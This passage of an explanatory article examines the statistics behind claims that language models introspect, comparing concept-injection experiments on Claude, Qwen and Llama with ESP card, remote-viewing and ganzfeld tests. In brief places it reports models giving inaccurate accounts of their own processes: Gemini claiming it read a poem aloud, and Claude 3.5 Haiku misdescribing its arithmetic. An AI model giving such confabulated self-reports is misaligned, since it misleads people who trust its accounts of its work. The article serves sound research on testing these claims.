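# Statistical standards for claims that language models can introspect

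## What introspection by a language model would be, and why ESP research is a useful comparison

Human introspection is the ability to notice and describe one's own thoughts, feelings and other mental states. Chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini run on language models, which are computer programs that continue text. Since 2025, several research groups have reported that language models can sometimes detect and describe what is going on inside them. Other groups have replied that the same results have simpler explanations. Much of this disagreement is statistical, because it depends on how often a model without any introspection would still give the right answer. Researchers argued over the same question for decades in experiments on extrasensory perception (ESP), which test whether people can name hidden targets without using any known sense.

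Introspection by a language model is an accurate report on its own internal state that is caused by that state, not inferred from the model's input or its own earlier words. Knowing what internal states a model has helps clarify what each part of this definition excludes.

### What a model computes

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts them. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) uses OLMo 3 32B, whose parameters anyone can download. It has 64 layers, with 5,120 activations per token at each layer. A mechanism called attention lets each token's list draw on the lists of earlier tokens, so changing the activations at one token can affect those at later tokens. At the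 last token, the model computes a logit, or raw score, for every possible next token. Software turns the logits into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Each word a model writes becomes part of its input. When the model then writes something true about itself, it may be using information in its activations that never appeared in the text, or it may be using the text itself, which anyone could have read.

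A fluent self-description does not show that a language model can introspect. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. The account listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision. According to the last step, Gemini had "read the poem aloud several times", which it has no means of doing. The training data of such models contain many human descriptions of thinking and writing, and a model trained to continue human text can produce similar descriptions on request.

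*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier finding about Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked to add 36 and 59, the model got the right answer using several internal mechanisms, including one for sums near 92. When asked how it had done so, it described intermediate steps that did not match its computation. Its description did match on another problem, which involved a square root, but a reader cannot tell from the wording of such reports which ones are accurate.

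It is also unclear why a model would have learned to introspect. The essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* points out that a model spends the first phase of its training predicting text that others wrote. Looking at its own activations would help little with that, and the "I" in those texts refers to people such as novelists or Reddit users, hardly ever to the model. Later phases reward answers that people find helpful and code or proofs that are correct, and it is again hard to explain how introspection would help. This is a reason for doubt, but it is not conclusive. The essay grants that noticing an odd combination of concepts could be useful in solving problems, and Comșa and Shanahan add that the ability to imitate introspection does not rule out real introspection.

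### Four criteria

The most widely discussed definition comes from a researcher at Anthropic. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, requires four things of a model's description of its own state:

1. *Accuracy.* The description must be true. A model that claims to know something it does not know fails.
2. *Grounding.* The description must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" only because training taught it the phrase is correct, and fails.
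3. *Internality.* The causal influence must run inside the model and not through text it has already written. A model that reads its own strange earlier replies and concludes that a user has tricked it out of its safety rules fails.
4. *Metacognitive representation.* The model must register the fact about its state before or while it puts that fact into words. If something in the activations pushes a model towards the word "love", and it therefore ends the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love", it fails.

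The fourth criterion is the hardest to test. Lindsey asks the model whether it notices any unexpected thought, instead of what it is thinking about. A push towards the word "love" does not by itself produce a "yes", so the model seems to need some further step to give that answer. Lindsey treats this as indirect evidence only and lists the lack of direct evidence as a limitation.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows that accurate reports of an internal state need not involve introspection in the richer sense that people usually mean. For example, a rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activations passes a threshold. Its reports would be accurate, and the altered state would directly cause them, but nothing in the rule would represent that state as a state. We cannot distinguish such a rule from richer introspection just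 by counting correct answers, however many there are. The fourth criterion therefore needs evidence about mechanisms, and statistics can contribute mainly to the first three.

Researchers also disagree about Lindsey's third criterion. Comșa and Shanahan require only an accurate report and a causal link between the state and the report. Their example is sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of the next token is. Gemini, running at a low temperature, correctly estimated from the style of its recent answers that the setting was low. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection, but it fails Lindsey's third criterion because the information passed through the model's own output.

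The underlying issue is privileged access, the philosophical term for knowledge of a system's own states that an equally equipped outsider could not obtain. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person knows about without observing their own behaviour, while everyone else needs outward evidence. The same paper reports that a different language model can estimate temperature from the same prompt and text, and that the model that wrote the text is no more accurate. Estimating temperature this way is not introspection under the definition used here, which excludes inference from a model's own earlier words.

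### Three families of test

In *concept injection*, researchers add a vector (a list of numbers) that represents a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations and then ask the model whether it detects anything. In Lindsey's trials, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time at the best setting.

In *self-prediction*, a model answers questions about its own behaviour, such as whether its reply to a given prompt would be an even or an odd number. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) compares the first model's accuracy with that of a second model trained on the same record of the first one's behaviour.

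In the third family, *predicting labels computed from activations*, Ji-An and colleagues sort sentences into two classes by the activations each one produces in the model. They then show the model some sentences with their labels and ask it to label a new one.

A recent overview, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. The three designs differ a good deal, but they share a basic structure. The researcher knows the right answer, the model has to produce it, and the researcher compares the number of successes with the number expected from a model that lacks introspection. An ESP card test has the same structure but a simpler setup.

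### The card test and its vocabulary

The psychologist J. B. Rhine began his card-guessing experiments at Duke University in 1930. The standard deck held 25 cards, five copies each of a circle, a plus sign, wavy lines, a square and a star. The experimenter shuffled the deck and picked up the cards one at a time, out of the subject's sight. The subject named a symbol for each, and the experimenter wrote it down. A person with no information about the cards should be right one time in five, or five hits per deck, on average.

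A. J. Linzmayer, a student, was one of Rhine's first high scorers. According to the Psi Encyclopedia, a reference work sympathetic to ESP, he guessed 404 of 1,500 cards correctly, compared with the 300 expected by chance. This example can illustrate all the basic statistical terms.

The *hit rate* is the share of trials on which the guess is right, here 404 out of 1,500, or 26.9 percent. The *null hypothesis* is the claim under test that nothing is going on: Linzmayer had no information about the cards, so each guess had a one-in-five probability of being right. That claim is not yet enough for a calculation. A *null model* is a full and precise account of what the data would look like if the null hypothesis were true. For the simplest one, assume that the shuffling was random, that one hit made the next neither more nor less likely, that nobody miscounted, and that Rhine had fixed the number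 of trials in advance. The number of hits then has a mean of 300 and a standard deviation (its typical distance from the mean) of

$$\sqrt{1500 \times 0.2 \times 0.8} \approx 15.5.$$

Linzmayer's score lies 6.7 standard deviations above the mean. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least this extreme if every assumption in the null model holds. Here it is less than one in ten billion. Because the calculation assumes that Linzmayer was guessing, the p-value is not the probability that he was, although people often read it that way.

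For a yes-or-no question, the hit rate alone can't show whether a subject can detect anything. Suppose an experimenter hands over sealed envelopes, some with a card inside and some empty, and asks each time whether there is a card. A subject who always says yes will be right about every full envelope. The experimenter therefore also needs to count how often the subject says yes to an empty one. The share of empty envelopes that get a yes is the *false-positive rate*. In an injection experiment, the empty envelopes correspond to *control trials*, which use the same prompt with no injection, and the false-positive rate is the share of these trials on which the model claims to detect an injection. A null model of responses without introspection must include the language model's tendency to say yes.

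Some model tests closely resemble the original card test. Rubin and colleagues give a model nine numbered sentences, disturb its activations at one of them, and ask which sentence was altered. The chance rate is one in nine, or 11.1 percent. In the most favourable setting, OLMo 3 32B was right 89.6 percent of the time, which is far enough above chance to rule out luck without a p-value.

### What beating chance establishes

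A tiny p-value rules out, for practical purposes, the null model used to calculate it, but doesn't show which part of that model is wrong. This is central to the definition in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016), where the p-value tests all the model's assumptions together, including those about how researchers ran the study and chose which results to present.

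*Replication and Meta-Analysis in Parapsychology* (Utts, 1991), a statistician's history of the field, describes how the economist and statistician F. Y. Edgeworth made this point about guessing experiments in 1885, before the card tests. Edgeworth put the probability against mere chance at 0.99996, but warned that the calculation was "silent as to the nature of that agency" behind the result, which might be "vulgar illusion or extraordinary law". In one of the experiments he analysed, one person made up a string of eight letters and another tried to guess it. People do not choose letters at random, so two people with similar habits will agree more often than the formula for chance allows, even without telepathy.

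Habits of this kind can produce scores above chance, and so can a *leak*, which is any route other than the claimed ability by which the right answer reaches the guesser or the scorer. In many of Rhine's tests, the card lay face up behind a small wooden shield, and critics noted that a subject might have seen it reflected in the experimenter's glasses.

As a control, Rhine took 1,000 calls on which Hubert Pearce, a divinity student, had scored 386 hits against an expected 200. He cut each pack once and compared the calls with the cards in their new order, and the hits fell to 204. This is good evidence that Pearce's habits and the make-up of the deck could not account for the 386 hits. It is no evidence against a leak, because cutting the packs destroys the match between card and call whether Pearce learned the cards by ESP or by looking at them. A control that breaks a link rules out only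 explanations that would produce the same score without that link.

A third way is *selection*, in which somebody decides after seeing the data what to count as a success or which results to report. In *Statistical Problems in ESP Research* (1978), Diaconis, a statistician and professional magician, describes watching a performer known as B.D. find a matching card exactly 14 places down in a second deck. B.D. had not said beforehand what would happen, so Diaconis also counted all the other coincidences that the audience would have found just as striking. The probability of some success was more than one in eight, although the match itself looked very improbable.

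All of these have counterparts in experiments on models. An injected vector makes the model more likely to talk about the concept, whether or not the model has noticed anything. A model may be biased towards answering "yes" or using certain words, and a researcher can try many layers and injection strengths and report the best result. These possibilities don't show that a particular positive result is wrong, but the null model has to include them before rejecting it provides much evidence about introspection. Diaconis argued that in complex and badly controlled ESP experiments, nobody could take the simple chance model seriously to begin with, so rejecting it is of little interest.

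### Why ESP, and how far the comparison goes

Any science that relies on small effects has met some of these faults, but ESP research is an unusually useful comparison because its experimenters mainly had to argue against chance. The psychologist Ray Hyman complained, in a passage quoted in The Skeptic's Dictionary, that they had no positive theory of what they were studying. They inferred ESP from whatever remained after they had excluded ordinary causes, and no one can list every ordinary cause in advance. Some of the work on models also relies on exclusion. Binder and colleagues say their definition of introspection rules out certain sources of a model's knowledge about itself but does not specify how the model gets that knowledge. Concept injection is less exposed to this problem because the experimenter changes the model's internal state on purpose and can check whether its report changes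 too.

Critics of ESP research also made mistakes. The probability theorist William Feller took long runs of matching symbols before and after a shuffle as proof that the cards in ESP experiments were badly shuffled. Such runs are bound to occur in a deck of 25 cards with only five symbols, and Diaconis concludes that Feller was confused. Feller repeated the charge through three editions of his textbook. Sceptical explanations of a language model's success therefore need to be checked as carefully as the success itself.

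The comparison is about method and does not imply that introspection in a language model is as improbable as ESP. A model's activations cause every word it writes, so there is a physical route from its internal states to its reports. Nobody has found such a route from a hidden card to a guesser's mind.

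## The concept injection experiment

Lindsey tried concept injection on nine Claude models that Anthropic had released, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, and on several unreleased variants. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) compares the technique to neurosurgery.

### Making a concept vector and adding it

To make a vector for bread, Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at the last token before its reply. Much of what those activations encode has little to do with bread: the text is in English, it is a request, and the model is about to answer it. To remove this shared part, he put 100 other words into the same prompt, among them "desks", "gondolas" and "laughter", and subtracted the average of their activations. For a concept $c$ at layer $\ell$, the vector is

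$$v_{c,\ell} = a_{c,\ell} - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} a_{i,\ell},$$

where $a_{c,\ell}$ stands for the activations recorded for the concept and $a_{i,\ell}$ for those recorded for the $i$-th comparison word.

The main experiment uses 50 randomly selected words, including dust, xylophones, secrecy and bread. The subtraction does not guarantee that a vector contains only the concept, and Lindsey lists this as a limitation. For example, he took the recording just as the model was about to talk about the word, so the vector may also contain a readiness to talk about it.

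During a trial, a program adds the vector to the model's activations $h_\ell$ at the layer the vector came from:

$$h_\ell \;\to\; h_\ell + \alpha\, v_{c,\ell}.$$

The injection strength $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. At strength 1, the program adds the unscaled difference between bread and the average word, and at strength 2 it adds twice that difference. The later layers then process the altered activations as they would any others.

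### The question and the scoring

Every trial opens with the same message, in which the user claims to be a researcher who can access the model's neural network and inject "thoughts" into it. The user says that half the trials will contain a thought about a specific word and the other half will be controls. The model's reply, "Ok," is scripted. The user then announces the first trial and asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" If the model does, the user wants it to say what the thought is about.

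The injection begins at the line break just before the trial announcement and continues through every token of the reply. The model therefore processes the explanation without the injected vector, but the vector is active while the model writes its answer.

Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spaced roughly evenly from the beginning of the model to the end. The appendix lists 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, each with a randomly drawn concept. Replies ran to 100 tokens and were sampled at temperature 1, so the model could answer the same prompt differently on different trials.

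Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the replies and counted one as a success only if it was coherent, answered yes, named the injected concept or a close relative, and reported noticing something before mentioning the concept. The last condition enforces Lindsey's internality criterion. Opus 4.1 failed this condition in one trial, where it first denied that there was an injected thought, then wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its normal mental state, and then changed its answer to yes. The judge's instructions exclude such replies.

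The instructions are slightly looser than the condition. They let the model report the thought "prior to, or along with" the word, and they list being "drawn to the idea of" the concept as an acceptable answer. In one of the published examples, Opus 4.1 reported "something unusual", immediately described a sense of dust, and gave an explicit yes only in the next paragraph.

### Results

Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. For Opus 4.1, the best layer was about two thirds of the way through the model, and strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", but had some success with every category Lindsey tried, including countries, famous people and verbs.

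Lindsey reports 0 false positives in 100 control trials for all production models, the versions that Anthropic offers to the public. This most naturally means 100 trials for each model.

The other 80 percent of injection trials failed in several ways. At low strengths, the model usually reported nothing. Sometimes it denied noticing anything even though the vector was plainly influencing its reply. After an injection of "ocean", it made such a denial and then remarked that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". At high strengths, the model talked about the concept instead of answering the question. After an injection of "vegetables", it said that fruits and vegetables were good for it. At still higher strengths, it often produced garbled text. The injection must therefore be strong enough for the model to notice but weak enough for it to answer the question, and that range differs from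 one concept to another.

Post-training, which follows the initial text-prediction phase, makes a large difference. Lindsey tested some base models, which have had no post-training. They had fairly high false-positive rates, and none had a net score above zero. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later study that Lindsey co-authored, also finds that the ability comes from post-training. Anthropic's unreleased "helpful-only" variants have the same base models as the public versions, but their post-training was designed to minimise refusals and puts less weight on harmlessness and honesty. Some of these variants often claimed to detect injections on control trials. Others, including the Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Haiku variants, succeeded significantly more often than they raised false alarms.

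The net score is the share of injection trials on which the model detects and correctly names the concept, minus the share of control trials on which it claims to detect something. Suppose a model claims detection on 60 percent of injection trials and 40 percent of control trials, and names the right concept in one out of six of its claims on injection trials. It is clearly responding to the injection, but its net score is 10 minus 40, or −30 percentage points. A score of zero or less therefore means that a model fails the combined task, but it may still be able to detect injections. This hardly matters for the production models, because they had no false positives to subtract.

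### What 50 and 100 trials can establish

Zero false positives in 100 trials does not mean that the true rate is zero. If a model falsely claims detection on a share $p$ of control trials, and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no false claim in 100 trials is $(1-p)^{100}$. For a true rate of 1 percent this comes to 37 percent, so a model like that would often produce a perfect record. The probability falls to 5 percent at

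$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03.$$

The one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the false positive rate is 3 percent, because any higher rate would produce no false positives less than one time in twenty. For $n$ trials without a false positive, the bound is approximately $3/n$.

The success rate is uncertain too. Lindsey gives it as "about 20%", so take 10 successes in 50 trials as an illustration. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated experiments, would include the true rate about 95 percent of the time. One common method, the Wilson interval, keeps every possible true rate $p$ that satisfies

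$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed rate and $n$ is the number of trials. In words, it keeps the rates under which the observed result would be no more than 1.96 standard deviations from what one would expect. For 10 out of 50, the interval runs from about 11 to 33 percent. The true rate at this setting could be one in nine or one in three, and because 20 percent is the best result from many combinations of layer and strength, it is probably somewhat too high as a forecast for a new run.

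Lindsey's error bars show the standard error, which is the estimated standard deviation of the observed rate. For 10 out of 50, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points, which is a reasonable guide to the uncertainty. For 0 out of 100, the usual formula gives zero, and an error bar of no length would wrongly imply that the false-positive rate is known exactly.

Samples this small also make it hard to rank the models. If one model succeeds on 10 trials out of 50 and another on 5, the difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from about −4 to 24. The good results of Opus 4 and 4.1 are more convincing because these two models also did best in two of the paper's other experiments. Among the remaining models, the more capable ones did not consistently do better.

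Chance still does not plausibly explain the main result. Even if the false-positive rate were 3 percent, 10 or more false claims in 50 trials would occur only about twice in a million runs, and each claim would also have to name the right concept. But this calculation assumes that a model without introspection is equally likely to answer yes on injection and control trials. Control trials alone cannot test this assumption because they contain no steering vector.

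### Lindsey's own controls

Lindsey ran several further tests to find out whether the vector itself could be making the model say yes. In one, he injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 20 unrelated questions to which the correct answer is no, such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" and "Do you get tired?" If the vectors made the model more agreeable or less sure of itself in general, it should have said yes more often, but it didn't. This is good evidence against a general yes-bias, although a model's "no" about an injected thought may be easier to change than its "no" about breathing underwater.

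Another possibility is that the vector makes the model tend to talk about a concept such as bread, and the only natural way to bring up bread in answer to the original question is to claim that someone injected it. Lindsey therefore changed the end of the question to ask the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could then mention bread while denying an injection. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 9 of 50 trials (18 percent). This result counts against the explanation, but less strongly than the similar percentages suggest. The interval runs from about 10 to 31 percent, so the experiment could easily have missed a drop from 20 percent to 12.

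Injecting random vectors tests whether any disturbance is enough to make the model claim detection. Opus 4.1 claimed to detect none of them until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the length of the concept vectors in the strength-2 trials. At that length, it claimed detection on only 9 of 100 trials. The direction of the vector therefore matters as well as its size, and directions that correspond to concepts are much more effective than random ones.

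At strength 4, reversed concept vectors worked about as well as the originals, although subtracting "bread" has no obvious meaning. With both random and reversed vectors, the words that the model claimed to notice, such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", had no discernible pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made them up, but points out that it may still have detected an injection. If so, detecting an injection and identifying its content are separate abilities, and the main experiment's success rate combines them.

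In the last of these tests, Opus 4.1 received no explanation of concept injection, only the question "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" It said yes 20 percent of the time with no injection and 42 percent of the time with a concept injected at the best layer. If each figure comes from 50 trials, the 95 percent interval for the increase is about 4 to 40 percentage points. But only 2 of the 50 replies under injection suggested any awareness of the concept. In one, after an injection of "amphitheaters", the model described concert halls "made of pure cognitive structure".

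Lindsey concludes that the explanation in the original prompt helps the model detect injections. After a small change to the question, Opus 4.1 also reported something unusual in 20 percent of trials without an injection, so its perfect record on control trials with the original prompt does not hold for every wording.

### The other three experiments

In a second experiment, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. A judge matched the word to one of ten candidates, so the chance rate on that half of the task was 10 percent. Every model did well above chance at getting both halves right. In the third experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's response and asked whether it had meant to say it. Models usually called the word an accident,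 but were less likely to do so if he had injected the matching concept before the word appeared. Injecting it afterwards had no such effect. In the fourth, he told models to think about something, such as aquariums, while copying out an unrelated sentence. Their activations resembled the aquarium vector more closely than when he told them not to think about aquariums. This experiment tests control over internal states, which Lindsey notes may not require introspection.

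### The experiment in two open-weight models

Only Anthropic can alter the activations of Claude models, so other researchers use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reran the existing versions of the experiment on a wide range of models and described the results so far as "fairly messy".

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used two large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They kept Lindsey's prompt and his 50 words and added 771 common nouns, for 821 concepts. They tried each concept once at every combination of layer and strength. For Llama, they tested nine strengths but based their main results on four, in part because the detection rate at the other five stayed below 25 percent at every layer.

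| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers tested | 15, from 20 to 90 | 8, from 20 to 90 |
| Strengths in the main results | 5, from 3.5 to 6 | 4, from 7 to 10 |
| Injection trials | 61,575 | 26,272 |
| Lowest detection rate | 3.6% (layer 80) | 4.3% (layer 70) |
| Highest detection rate | 53.9% (layer 30) | 31.7% (layer 30) |
| Lowest identification rate | 1.3% (layer 80) | 0.7% (layer 80) |
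| Highest identification rate | 13.9% (layer 70) | 12.9% (layer 30) |
| False positives on control trials | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

The identification rate is the closest equivalent of Lindsey's 20 percent, since it also requires the model to claim detection and name the concept, but the two are not directly comparable. Lederman and Mahowald averaged their rates over the strengths, while Lindsey took the best one, which makes their figure lower. They also left incoherent replies out of their totals and told their judge, Claude 3 Haiku, to be very lenient, so that "cold" could count as a correct answer for "snow". Both of these choices make their figure higher.

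Both models claimed detection much more often than they named the right concept. Qwen claimed detection in more than half of its coherent replies at layer 30, but it identified at most 13.9 percent of the concepts, and that peak came at a different layer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude from this and several further experiments that the models can detect that something has happened without reliably identifying what, though their additional controls cast doubt on the detection claims at many layers.

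The main weakness of the basic comparison is its small number of control trials. With 0 false positives in 30 trials, the upper bound on Qwen's false-positive rate is 9.5 percent. For Llama, with 0 in 50, it is 5.8 percent. The highest detection rates are far above these bounds, but the lowest are below them. Lederman and Mahowald report that detection rates were above zero at every layer, and significantly so in a regression across layers. But a detection rate of 3.6 percent may not exceed the rate at which Qwen would claim detection with no injection.

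More injection trials would do little to settle this, because Qwen already has up to 4,105 per layer and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the control trials. If about 300 control trials produced no false claims, the upper bound on the false-claim rate would fall to 1 percent.

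## Leaks through the model's own words, the injection and the scorer

After an injection, the right concept can get into a model's answer without any introspection, and control trials can't show how it got there. In ESP experiments, too, subjects and judges could sometimes find the right target through a leak.

### Two leaks in ESP experiments

In the 1970s, the physicists Russell Targ and Harold Puthoff of the research institute SRI International reported that people could describe distant places by "remote viewing". One experimenter drove to a site such as a church or a railway station. At an agreed time, a subject who had stayed behind described whatever came to mind, while another experimenter asked questions and recorded the session. After a series of nine trials, a judge visited each site and ranked the transcripts by how well they matched it. The rankings were far more accurate than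 would be expected by chance.

Marks and Kammann (1978), in *Information transmission in remote viewing experiments*, repeated the experiments without success. They suspected that remarks in SRI's transcripts had helped the judge. Marks (1982), in *Remote Viewing Revisited*, lists many such remarks, including dates and references to sites visited earlier. In the fourth trial of one series, Targ mentioned "having 3 successes behind you". This revealed that the transcript was the fourth, and the judge could match it to the fourth site because SRI had provided a list of the sites in the order of the visits. Puthoff denied giving the judge an ordered list in 1978, but two years later he wrote to Marks that it had happened by mistake.

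Marks then tested whether the cues alone were enough. For six transcripts from a second series, he gave three judges in New Zealand, 12,000 km from the sites, the cue phrases and the lists and map that the SRI judge had received, but none of the subject's descriptions. Perfect rankings would add up to 6, and random rankings would average 21. The SRI judge had scored 9, and the New Zealand judges scored 10, 8 and 8. One of them explained his reasoning step by step, and he relied only on dates, distances on the map and a stray mention of a pumpkin field.

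The SRI judge may not have used the cues, but his score is no evidence for remote viewing, because the cues alone can produce an equally good score. Puthoff, Targ and the psychologist Charles Tart replied that in their replication studies they had shuffled the site lists and the transcripts separately and had checked the transcripts for cues. Those are the right safeguards, but Marks doubted how well they had been carried out, because he found 24 cues in the six transcripts.

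The *ganzfeld* experiment (German for "whole field") had a leak at a different point. Pooley (2024) describes the standard procedure in *Optimising methodological practices within psychology*. A receiver sits in red light with a translucent cover over the eyes and listens to steady noise through headphones. In another room, a sender looks at a randomly chosen picture or video clip while the receiver describes any impressions aloud. Afterwards, the receiver sees four pictures or clips, including the target, and rates how closely each matches those impressions. A trial is a hit if the receiver rates the target as the closest match, so the chance rate is 25 percent.

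In some early studies, the four pictures shown to the receiver included the print that the sender had held. Fingerprints, smudges or warmth could have distinguished it from the three decoys. Later experimenters gave the receiver a duplicate set and kept the sender's copy away. Bem and Honorton (1994), in *Does Psi Exist?*, note that the sceptic Ray Hyman and the parapsychologist Charles Honorton, who disagreed about much of this research, both found no correlation between weak protection against such leaks and a study's results. Handling cues may therefore not explain the early successes. But researchers can't rule them out when the receiver sees the sender's print, and a second set of prints is inexpensive.

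In a concept injection test, the prompt is the same whichever concept the experimenter injects, so the model cannot infer the answer from the prompt. (In tests that use labels computed from activations, by contrast, the sentence itself may predict the label.) The answer can still leak through the text the model has already written, the injected vector, or the judge who scores the reply.

### Words the model has already written

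If an injected vector makes a model write "bread" for no obvious reason, the model can infer from that word that someone injected bread, just as anyone else reading the reply could. To exclude such cases, Lindsey requires the model to report noticing something before it mentions the concept. If the model says "yes" before anything related to bread appears in its reply, it cannot have inferred the injection from that word.

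The rule protects the claim of detection but not the name that follows. In one of Lindsey's published examples, the injected concept is "poetry". Opus 4.1 first reports something like an injected thought and compares it to "a gentle intrusion or a whisper". It suggests "language itself, or perhaps poetry" only in the next paragraph, after it has written a whole paragraph that the vector influenced and that may contain hints. The judge has no instruction to look for hints between the claim and the name. It would also miss a change of style before the claim, since it checks only for the concept word and closely related words.

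The rule can also reject genuine detections, since a model might register an injection internally and still say the concept word first. Such errors lower the measured success rate, which is safer than inflating it when the claim is that models can introspect.

A stricter way to close this leak is to look at the start of the answer, when the model has written nothing except the scripted "Ok." Lederman and Mahowald had a judge assess Qwen's replies word by word at one layer and strength, and in a substantial share of them the decision about detection was clear from the first token. Sridharan, in *Introspection or entropy?*, goes further by allowing only "YES" or "NO" as an answer and measuring their logits at the first token. With either method, the model has no words of its own to interpret, but the vector may still push it towards "yes" in some other way.

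Lederman and Mahowald also created this leak on purpose. They replaced the scripted "Ok." with the name of the concept, so the model appeared to have answered the researcher's explanation with "Bread." On control trials, neither Qwen nor Llama claimed to detect an injection, so a strange word in the model's own earlier text was not enough to produce a yes answer.

On injection trials, the visible word greatly improved identification. Qwen's rate of correct identification rose from 6.1 to 23.8 percent at layer 35, and Llama's rose from 8.1 to 17.4 percent at layer 40. Detection rose too, but by at most 11.4 percentage points in Qwen and 7.8 in Llama, and at every layer the gain in identification was larger. Lederman and Mahowald take this as evidence that detection and identification use different mechanisms. It also shows that identification is more vulnerable to this leak than detection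 is. The experiment doesn't show how much the leak contributes to ordinary trials, in which the model's earlier words rarely contain the complete answer.

### A vector that is still active

In Lindsey's main experiment and in the basic version of Lederman and Mahowald's, the injection continues while the model writes its reply. Once the model has written "Yes, I detect an injected thought about", the next word has to name something, and the injected vector makes one name more likely. Sridharan calls this "concept leakage".

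A little arithmetic shows why the vector could supply the name without having forced the model to say the word earlier. If the vector adds $\delta$ to the logit of one word and leaves the others unchanged, the odds of that word are multiplied by $e^\delta$:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{\delta}\,\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the word's probability without the vector and $p'$ is its probability with it. Suppose that $\delta$ is 5, so the odds rise by a factor of about 148. At the start of the reply, "bread" might have a probability of one in a billion, and the vector would raise it only to about one in seven million. After "an injected thought about", where any noun would fit, it might have a probability of 0.1 percent, and the same push would raise it to 13 percent. The reply would then look like a detection followed by a correct identification, and it would satisfy Lindsey's rule about the order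 of the two.

Lindsey accepts much of this. He writes that it is "not surprising" for a model to talk about the concept once it has noticed an injection, and that the noticing is what needs explaining. For the same reason, he gives less weight to trials in which he only asked models what they were thinking about.

Naming the correct concept is therefore weak evidence of introspection, however long the list of possible concepts. The vector affects the model's words whether or not the model can introspect. With 50 concepts, a one-in-fifty chance of naming the right one applies only to a model with no information about the concept, so it is the wrong baseline for a steered model. The right baseline is how often a steered model produces the concept when asked a question that calls for some noun but has nothing to do with its internal state.

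Another approach is to switch the vector off before the model answers. Lederman and Mahowald did this with Qwen, using the same concepts, layers and strengths as before but ending the injection with the last token of the user's message. They then compared the detection rate and the share of replies that mentioned the concept with those under continuous injection.

| Layers | Claims of detection | Mentions of the concept |
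|---|---|---|
| 20 to 40 | little or no change | no significant change |
| 45 | no significant change | slightly fewer (p = 0.026) |
| 50 to 90 | little or no change | significantly fewer (p < 0.001 at each layer) |

Detection hardly depended on whether the vector was still active while the model was writing. The difference was not significant at four of the 15 layers and was small at the others. With up to 4,105 trials per layer in each condition, a change of three or four percentage points would probably have been detectable. So the vector's effect during writing does not explain the model's claim to have detected something.

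From layer 50 onwards, though, the vector supplied many of the names. Much of Qwen's peak identification rate in the basic experiment, which came at layer 70, therefore reflects this leak.

Below layer 45, the explanation has to be different, because stopping the injection made no significant difference to how often the concept came up. The vector can keep influencing the reply after the injection stops, because the prompt's tokens keep their altered activations and attention lets every later token draw on them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who also stop injecting early, found information about the concept in those stored activations during the reply. Lederman and Mahowald point out that such information may persist and affect what the model writes without the model recognising it as something about its own state, so the result doesn't mean that Qwen read the concept off its own internal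 state.

Their last experiment measured how far into the reply the name appears. They ran Qwen repeatedly at layers 20, 25, 30 and 35, at the two strengths that had given the best results in other controls. Wrong names came after about 12 words on average, whether the name was "apple" (the usual wrong guess) or something else. Right names came after about 15 words at layer 20 and about 43 words at layer 35. In the word-by-word scoring, claims of detection came first, then wrong names, then right ones.

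Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model falls back on a default guess unless the steering has had time to push it towards the injected concept. This fits a model that detects an injection first and acquires the concept's name later, but it is weaker evidence about where the name comes from. Slow introspection would also produce late answers. So would a difference in reply length, because a model that says "apple" straight away has already answered, while one that describes the supposed thought at length has more time to arrive at the right answer.

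Ending the injection early did not significantly reduce mentions of the concept at any of the four layers in the timing experiment. If Qwen named the concept late at layer 35 because the vector was acting on each new word, switching the vector off should have made those late names rarer. A lasting effect of the prompt, or hints in the 40 or so words the model had already written, would fit the results of both experiments better. An experimenter could separate these two possibilities by stopping the injection early and also requiring the name within the first few words.

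### A judge who knows the answer

In the ganzfeld experiment, the receiver compares their impressions with four pictures without knowing which is the target. A receiver who sees resemblances everywhere is no more likely to pick the target, because they see them in the decoys too. The remote-viewing judge wasn't supposed to know the target either, which is why the cues were so damaging.

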